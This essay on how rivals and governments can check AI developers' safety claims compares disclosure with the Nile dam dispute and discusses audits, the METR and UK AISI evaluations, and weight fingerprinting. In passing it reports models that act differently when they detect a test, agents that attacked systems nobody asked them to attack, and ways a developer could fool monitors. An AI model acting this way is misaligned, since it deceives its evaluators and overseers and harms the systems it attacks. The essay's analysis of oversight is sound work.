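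AI developers have at least published rules, while Egypt and Ethiopia never agreed on any. Anthropic issued the first such safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. But each company wrote its own policy and can rewrite it.

Rivals see neither the dam's release records nor an AI developer's usage logs. The missing logs matter more, because Sudan's gauge measures the water Ethiopia releases regardless of what Ethiopia records, while no comparable outside measurement exists for the use of an AI model. If criminals use a model to break into a power company, investigators may find the intrusion without ever learning which model they used.

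A satellite can photograph the whole reservoir without Ethiopia's consent, but the images can't show what Ethiopia would do in a drought. Someone testing a public AI model can simulate an emergency and see how the model responds, and can repeat the test many times, but only with models that the developer chooses to offer.

### The tested model and the model in use

A system card describes a model as it was when the developer tested it. Anthropic published its cards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks apart. A foreign ministry that spent three months studying the first card would have finished after Fable 5.1 came out.

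The most informative tests are often the slowest, so their results are the most likely to be out of date when they arrive. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. It then looked for better evidence and supported an extensive laboratory trial. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after turning on the safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

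Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which give its overall judgement of the danger from its models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these appear every three to six months instead of with each new model. If Anthropic releases a model in between that it considers significantly more capable, it must explain how that model changes the analysis.

### Models that stay inside the company

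Developers also use unreleased models to write software and run experiments, and may never sell some of them. Outsiders know very little about this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early survey of the subject, describes a "significant information gap" about how companies use their models internally.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a company's internal use of AI models as "upstream" of public release, because a company that uses its best model for research is shaping the models it will sell later. A competitor that tests only today's public model therefore sees the result of earlier decisions.

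Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, which Williams and Freund considered a real advance. But the reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, that includes any model doing large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic then has 30 days from its determination to publish a discussion of the model, and that determination could come some time after employees start using the model.

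In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. A competitor could see from Anthropic's system cards that each Claude model was better than the last, but would have had trouble seeing how fast the work was going inside the company, or why. If METR is right, a six-month-old safety report is now about as out of date on those tasks as a year-old one used to be.

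Promises about internal use are just as hard to check from outside. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experimental 14-day wait after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, staff would not use the model for research into making future models more capable (Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). A rival can't tell when the 14 days start, how staff use the model during them, or whether Anthropic thinks a particular model advances the frontier.

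### Safeguards that change after publication

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about the security half of *ASL-3*, the set of safeguards it was about to switch on for its most capable models. The security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them.

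The standard kept its name, so a competitor who read only that Anthropic had "ASL-3 security" would not have noticed the revision. Anthropic called the revision minor and listed it publicly. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had believed the company was aiming to protect its weights even from skilled employees with authorised access. He thought that aim was unrealistic in the time available. He was probably right, but a foreign government that feared theft by an employee would be unlikely to consider the difference minor.

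A freelance journalist made a related complaint that month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, he argued that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, the next level up. He later clarified that a marked-up PDF linked from Anthropic's version page discussed the change, though the page itself didn't highlight it. Anthropic had technically disclosed the change, much as Ethiopia could say that an answer was somewhere in its 150 documents.

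A rival that wants to rely on the policy has to keep rereading it, because Anthropic issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Most of the later edits were small, but one strengthened oversight by letting the trust that helps govern the company request outside review of a risk report.

### Missing results and missed abilities

In September 2026, Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in Anthropic's safety documents, as quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

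A developer can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish, even when every published result is true. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a safety test on each run. If the developer runs the test ten times and can publish whichever result it likes, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. A reader who sees only that pass cannot tell how many times the developer ran the test.

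Outsiders seldom learn about an unreported failure, but they can sometimes see that a result is missing. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it cited the ambiguous biological evidence as a reason. Karnofsky mentioned that this evidence included a randomised trial whose results were still "forthcoming". Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but when it used the trial to explain a major decision, its competitors had only its summary.

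There is better evidence that Anthropic had a motive to judge its own tests generously. Under its old policy, if it declared that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, it would have to add very expensive safeguards or even stop. Williams and Freund describe this as an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky, who advised the company on the policy, wrote that its risk assessment seemed "subject to distortive pressures". He used this to argue for loosening the policy, but it is also a reason to doubt any safety assessment whose author would lose a lot by failing it.

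A test can also miss an ability because the tester asks for it badly. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of many attempts. These techniques can change the result greatly. A model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of single attempts will solve it at least once in twenty independent attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

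By February 2026 the company was less sure. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the threshold it then used. But it said this capability was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Rare faults are also difficult to detect because a test may have too few runs to reveal them. In the 2025 cross-tests, OpenAI ran its deception scenarios 1,300 times on each model. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 runs would have about an 88 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of that size. If people gave the released model a million similar tasks a day, the fault would appear about a hundred times daily.

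Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently as a result, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 policy consisted of conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards, or pause development if they weren't ready. A competitor might therefore slow its own development, expecting that Anthropic would not rush ahead with a dangerous model.

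On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations.

The company mainly argued that one careful developer can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. If one did stop, the company warns in its policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

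Anthropic also pointed to the ambiguous tests. Under the original plan, a model crossing a clear line would alarm other companies and governments into acting too. But Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the line, which made a weak case for asking anyone else to stop. Governments had done little, and a single company might be unable to put some of the planned safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND has said that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

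In a more personal account, Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the weights against governments by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would amount to a pause. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do either alone, and that it would look like raising a false alarm while the evidence of danger was so unclear.

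Most of the critics were troubled more by the broken promise than by the reasoning. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one person recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it wants. Another said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but disputed much of the other criticism.

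In November 2026 a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technology executives accused Anthropic, in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, of using safety as branding while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement the day before the company's shares began trading. "Quietly" doesn't fairly describe the February decision, which the company explained at length on the day it took effect, but it is a better description of the 2025 footnote.

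A careful reader could also have seen that the promise allowed an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second extended this to any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the exception was in a footnote. Egypt had less excuse for missing a similar exception in 2015, because the declaration it signed stated openly that the dam's owner could adjust the yearly rules.

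Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds, partly because Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. They also thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher about the change but agreed that breaking a commitment openly was better than breaking it silently later. I think they are right about honesty, but a competitor reads the policy to predict what Anthropic will do, and the new version is less useful for that.

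Anthropic's remaining duty to pause depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon build a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. So if OpenAI and Google publish safety evidence that Anthropic can't check, the second promise may never take effect.

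On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A rival who had studied Anthropic's policy in February would have had little reason to expect the delay. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international deal.

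### Where the comparison with the dam fails

Ethiopia could run its dam in a way that ruined an Egyptian harvest without losing any water itself, but an AI developer can't count on escaping the harm its own systems cause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would hurt Anthropic and its competitors along with everyone else.

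Crawford and Sobel's reasoning suggests that this shared danger should make developers' unchecked statements more believable than Ethiopia's were about droughts, but mainly when those statements are warnings. A company that tells its competitors about a dangerous fault gains little if the warning is false, whereas a reassurance helps it sell the model. A company that would receive all the profit from a risky release and suffer a tiny part of the harm may also accept a risk that the rest of the world would refuse. Some harms aren't shared at all. If one government uses a model to spy on another, only one side is harmed, as in the Nile dispute.

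The documents also differ in content. Egypt couldn't have used the dam's stability report to build a copy, and it had no site for one. A competitor might learn from a detailed AI safety report which training method fixed a fault, and a criminal might learn which requests get past a filter. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore weigh the risks of disclosure as well as the benefits for each kind of information they want companies to provide. Anthropic lists trade secrets and public safety among its reasons for removing material from risk reports. The outside reviewers who see the full text are not allowed to reveal a model's design, cost or size.

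These are good reasons for secrecy, and they make silence harder to interpret. Unlike Grossman's honest apple seller, who had no reason to stay silent, an honest AI developer has several, and a careless developer can give the same reasons.

AI companies sometimes disclose secrets, and more readily than Egypt and Ethiopia ever exchanged reservoir records. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers use it to set common limits and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that companies rarely share such data and that the measure leaves out the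 later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems.

A rival company's greatest advantage over Egypt is that it can test the product. Egypt couldn't test the dam under drought conditions, but OpenAI could question Claude for as long as Anthropic gave it access. Thousands of customers and researchers can do the same with a public model. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help make nerve gas, someone will probably test that within hours, so making a false claim is a foolish risk.

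Outsiders are much less likely to catch a false claim about AI training than one about a dam. Satellite data contradicted Ethiopia's figure for the 2021 filling, but no satellite can check Anthropic's six-week delay. Data centres are visible from space, but they look much the same whether their chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Competitors may notice if the next Claude arrives late, but by then they will have decided whether to slow down themselves, and a model can be late for many reasons.

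Employees make up for some of this. Anthropic gives its ordinary staff the full risk reports and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. An outright lie is therefore risky for the company, because many people would recognise it. These measures help less against an optimistic judgement that most staff share.

Whether a rival has better grounds for trust than Egypt had depends on the claim. It has better grounds for believing a system card about how a public model answers ordinary requests than Egypt had for believing a drawing of an unfinished dam. But it has worse grounds for believing a developer about its internal models, usage records or future restraint than Egypt had for believing Ethiopia about the level of the reservoir. A competing company may be able to accept that, since much of what it wants to know concerns products it can test,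 but a competing government mostly wants to know about the models and customers it can't see.

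## How could an AI developer's claims be checked without giving a rival its secrets?

A rival wants to know whether a developer's claim is true, while the developer wants to keep its evidence private. Both can get much of what they want if a third party examines the evidence and reports only a conclusion. The rival then has to trust the examiner instead of the developer, so it matters who chooses the examiner, what the examiner may see, and whether anyone looks again after the model's release.

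These are the main arrangements, roughly in order of depth:

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival or assessor tests the public model | How the model answers the tester's questions | Anything about unreleased models or internal use | Little that customers don't already get |
| An outside assessor gets deeper access and unredacted evidence | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Whether the developer held some evidence back | The assessor's staff learn some secrets |
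| A panel that both sides name, with neutral members | Much the same, but the rival finds it harder to dismiss | Whether the developer held some evidence back | The rival's own nominees learn some secrets |
| A regulator holds the full file | Whether the developer has met its legal duties | Much that would satisfy a government that distrusts the regulator | Officials learn the secrets |
| Monitoring continues after release | Whether the tested model and its safeguards are still in use | Anything on computers the monitors don't know about | A lasting view of its operations, perhaps including users' data |

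Anyone with an account can already test a public model, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test a little more by relaxing some safeguards. The claims that are harder to check depend on evidence that only the developer has.

### Reading behind the redactions

METR, the nonprofit that estimated how fast Anthropic's research was moving, has read such evidence several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that a model will do serious damage on its own initiative, for instance by secretly weakening the software it is writing. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR agreed with its assessment.

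Someone who has read a redacted passage can tell the public whether it would have changed the conclusion. METR did this for four competitors in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Google therefore has an assurance about OpenAI's redactions from a reviewer who saw the evidence, without seeing OpenAI's secrets itself.

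An assessor can also disagree with the developer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR read additional non-public material and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this. The risk may still be very low, but a competitor who had read only Anthropic's report would have had more confidence in the report than METR did.

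METR published two versions of that review, the second accounting for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) recommends the original, which is based on the report as METR first received it. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could get a bad review replaced by correcting the report.

But METR depends on developers for access. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of a risk report, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report. If assessors work only by invitation, a rival may have no outside assessment when it most wants one.

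### A government tests a warning

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published evidence about a claim OpenAI had made to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's highest danger rating for hacking ability is "Critical". It defines a model as Critical if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI considers both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to meet this threshold.

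The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak point for models to find, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

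Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence, even though the sample is small. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78 per cent, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding every time. The institute said its findings supported OpenAI's rating.

The word "supported" fits because the conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards off, so the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the model performs with safeguards on, as in public use.

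So the institute checked OpenAI's warning about the model's capabilities but not its reassurance about the safeguards. A rival would want both checked, since it needs to know what the model can do and how reliably the safeguards stop people from using it that way. The warning was still worth checking, because a "Critical" rating also advertises the model as very capable.

The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it tested models on challenges that use real software and hardware. It found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the hard challenges, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither model solved any in the top tier. This doesn't contradict the British result, because Irregular was testing whether the models could discover unknown flaws, and OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two abilities. But a rival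 who read only Irregular's findings would get a different impression from one who read only the British findings.

If one assessor gave several companies' models the same test, competitors could compare themselves without exchanging anything directly. The AI Security Institute had earlier run Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network, where the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute expects to test other developers' frontier models in future.

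This check required OpenAI to give up some secrecy by letting British government staff use an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. Britain is an American ally, so OpenAI presumably considered the risk small. The Chinese government might see the same arrangement more as two allies sharing a weapon than as an inspection.

### Shared panels and secret files

A panel like the one that reviewed Ethiopia's dam could address that suspicion, because each side would have its own experts in the room. Two AI companies could each name a scientist who doesn't work on competing products, then choose the other members together. Judging by the dam review, they would first need to agree on what the panel will publish, so that neither can misquote a confidential report, and to state that taking part doesn't mean approving the model.

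Such a panel would be much harder for governments to arrange. A Chinese nominee who examined an unreleased American model would learn things that the US government tries to keep from China, and an American nominee in Beijing could do the same. If the nominees saw only what both governments considered harmless, they might miss the most important evidence. The panel may therefore suit competing companies or friendly governments better than rival governments, which need it most.

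If a developer leaves the file with a regulator, no rival has to see it. The United States has moved in this direction since an executive order of 2 June 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that companies could volunteer for a government review of their frontier models before release, but that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for the review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that major developers agreed to the arrangement at a meeting on 4 August, while smaller ones were unhappy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework.

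Officials can ask for more than a company would show a competitor. But if nobody else knows what they ask, or what answer would worry them, a competitor learns very little from knowing that a model was reviewed. A foreign government may become more alarmed, because it now knows that Washington sees some models early, on terms it can't read.

### A fingerprint for a model

All these examinations go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It recommends that auditors inspect slow-changing things such as company governance once or twice a year, review major events such as releases when they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

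Suppose a competitor wants to know that a model passed certain safety tests and that customers are still getting the same model. The parties could proceed like this:

1. The developer puts the file containing the model's weights through a *cryptographic hash function*. This is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. A common version, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The developer gives the string to the assessor and the competitor.
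2. All three agree on what the tests will measure and what counts as a pass. The assessor writes the questions and keeps them secret, so that the developer can't train the model to answer them. The assessor can also hand over a fingerprint of the question file. If anyone later suspects it of switching to easier questions, a referee can compare the file with the fingerprint.
3. The assessor goes to the developer's premises, calculates the fingerprint of the model there and confirms that it matches. It runs the tests in an isolated room and takes away only the results.
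4. On dates that the developer doesn't know in advance, the assessor picks some of the computers serving customers and checks the fingerprint of the model on each.

If the developer changes a single weight among a trillion, the string that serves as the model's fingerprint changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint, or to reconstruct the model from it, so a competitor could keep the fingerprint without learning anything about how the model works.

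But matching fingerprints show only that two files are identical. A dangerous model's fingerprints would match too, so reassurance about safety has to come from the tests, despite their weaknesses.

The assessor also has to trust the computer that calculates the fingerprint. A dishonest developer could program its machine to display the expected fingerprint no matter which model was running. One remedy is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or altering it. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, a process called *attestation*. OpenMined, a group that develops software for working with private data, has tried enclaves on Nvidia chips with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues note that those trials used only small systems that weren't serving customers.

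A model can also behave differently without any change to its weights. The developer might relax a filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions or give it access to a new tool. The assessor can fingerprint those parts too, but developers adjust them often, and each adjustment would produce a mismatch. Storing the weights in a more compact form to save money would also produce one, though the model's answers may hardly change. The developer would have to register every version, and the assessor would have to decide which ones need new tests.

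A looser check avoids some of this trouble. The assessor records how the tested model tends to answer a large set of questions, then puts the same questions to the public model and compares the patterns, which Brundage and colleagues call statistical signatures. The assessor can collect these without visiting a data centre, but might miss a small, dangerous change.

Spot checks are reliable only when there are many of them. If a developer serves customers from 10,000 machines and secretly runs a different model on 100 of them, an assessor who checks 100 machines at random has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the substitutes. An assessor who checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. No number of checks will find the other model if it runs in a building that isn't on the assessor's list, and this would worry a foreign government more than it would worry a competing company.

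Even pass-or-fail results can reveal a model's score. If a competitor can repeatedly ask whether the score is above or below a limit it chooses, it can halve the range of possible scores with each answer. After five answers, it would know the score to within about 3 per cent of the scale. The parties should therefore fix a small number of limits before the tests begin.

### The White House accord

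Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

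The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of this kind. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

On 3 December the White House announced dates, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and it will "aim to" have the board committee meet. (The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI.)

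Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges to hire auditors set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor could even start work a month before the company has settled its own minimum standards.

It isn't yet clear whether these auditors will see unreleased models, usage logs and unredacted risk reports, or mainly interview staff and read policies. Nor is it clear whether a company can replace an auditor who criticises it. The word "independent" in the accord could mean anything from a firm with no other business with the developer to one that also sells it consulting. It is also unclear how much of an auditor's findings competitors will read. If the findings go only to the board, the accord may make the companies safer without giving their rivals much reason to believe that they are.

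### How deep could an audit go?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit that can be used to judge what the new auditors deliver. Their cost estimates are very rough, and the last column shows what they expected as of January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What it should catch | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company deliberately hides | Early pilots done |
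| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with chips or monitoring equipment | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Tricks that no expert has thought of | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

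They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's work at Anthropic, which included access to unredacted reports, internal data and staff interviews, already has some features of the second level.

The upper levels rely on *compute accounting*, tracking what a company's chips were doing well enough to notice if a large amount of work is missing from the records. Auditors could use it to check the promises that are hardest to verify from outside. If Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by six weeks, an auditor with reliable records for every large group of chips could confirm it. The auditor would only need to tell OpenAI that no run above an agreed size had started, not how Anthropic trains its models. The technique is still difficult, and at the lower levels auditors would mostly have to take a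 company's word about its chips.

Even the third level would not satisfy a government that expected the other side to cheat whenever it could. Brundage and colleagues call only the fourth level "treaty-grade", and they think a US-China agreement on safety standards might eventually need it. It would combine tamper-evident records from the chips with short-notice inspections, several mutually independent teams of auditors, and rewards for employees who reveal unrecorded computing. Auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. Parts of this system exist separately, but nobody can yet run all of it together.

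Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The owner feared that the equipment might record the weapon's design, and the inspectors had to worry that the owner might have rigged it to always show green. The three parties built prototypes but never used them under an agreement.

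A secure enclave would raise the same suspicions. If an American company made the chip, Chinese officials might suspect that it was designed to spy on a Chinese model or to give false results about an American one. American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. Better cryptography alone won't solve this, because somebody has to make the hardware and the other side has to be able to examine it. The exchange of testing methods now planned between Washington and Beijing is much more modest and doesn't require either government to open a data centre.

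### Leaks, law, money and false comfort

Developers have good reason to fear leaks. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Every extra person with access could also leak them. Companies considering a merger already manage this risk by showing sensitive files to a "clean team", whose members can analyse them but take no part in decisions where the information would give one side an advantage. An AI developer can also split the work among assessors so that nobody sees everything, and make them legally liable for leaks.

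Even with these measures, an expert who later joins a competitor can still remember a clever training method she saw. A waiting period before such moves would help, but the best protection is to give assessors only the information they need to check the claim. For example, an assessor can confirm how often a safeguard failed last month from the counts and a sample of the logs, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

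Companies that tell each other their costs or launch plans may break competition law in America or Europe, because each can then compete less hard without fear of losing customers. They can avoid much of this problem by giving their information separately to an assessor who publishes only safety results. Agreeing that nobody will release a model until everybody has passed would be riskier, since it could look like an agreement to restrict supply. A voluntary accord doesn't exempt companies from competition law, even if a president signs it, so they would probably want legal clearance first.

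The objection about money has a precedent in the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and, from the third level up, to be paid by someone other than the company they examine.

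An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as for money. METR can't review an unredacted report unless Anthropic agrees to show it, and that might tempt METR to be gentle. METR's critical review in May 2026 and Anthropic's decision to let it back in that autumn are some evidence against that. But one good relationship doesn't show what a less confident company would do after a bad review. A rule requiring developers to admit an assessor would be safer than relying on their goodwill.

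A shallow audit could do more harm than none. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could pass a three-week test of one product and advertise itself as independently audited, and a careful competitor might relax when it shouldn't, even if everything in the audit were true. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere.

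Auditors can reduce this danger by stating which models they examined, how deeply, and what changes would invalidate their findings. For example, an audit of Claude Fable with its safeguards on should lapse if Anthropic loosens them, and the auditors should state that it doesn't cover the less restricted Mythos. A competitor who reads those limits can judge how far to rely on the audit, but a customer who sees only a badge on a website probably can't.
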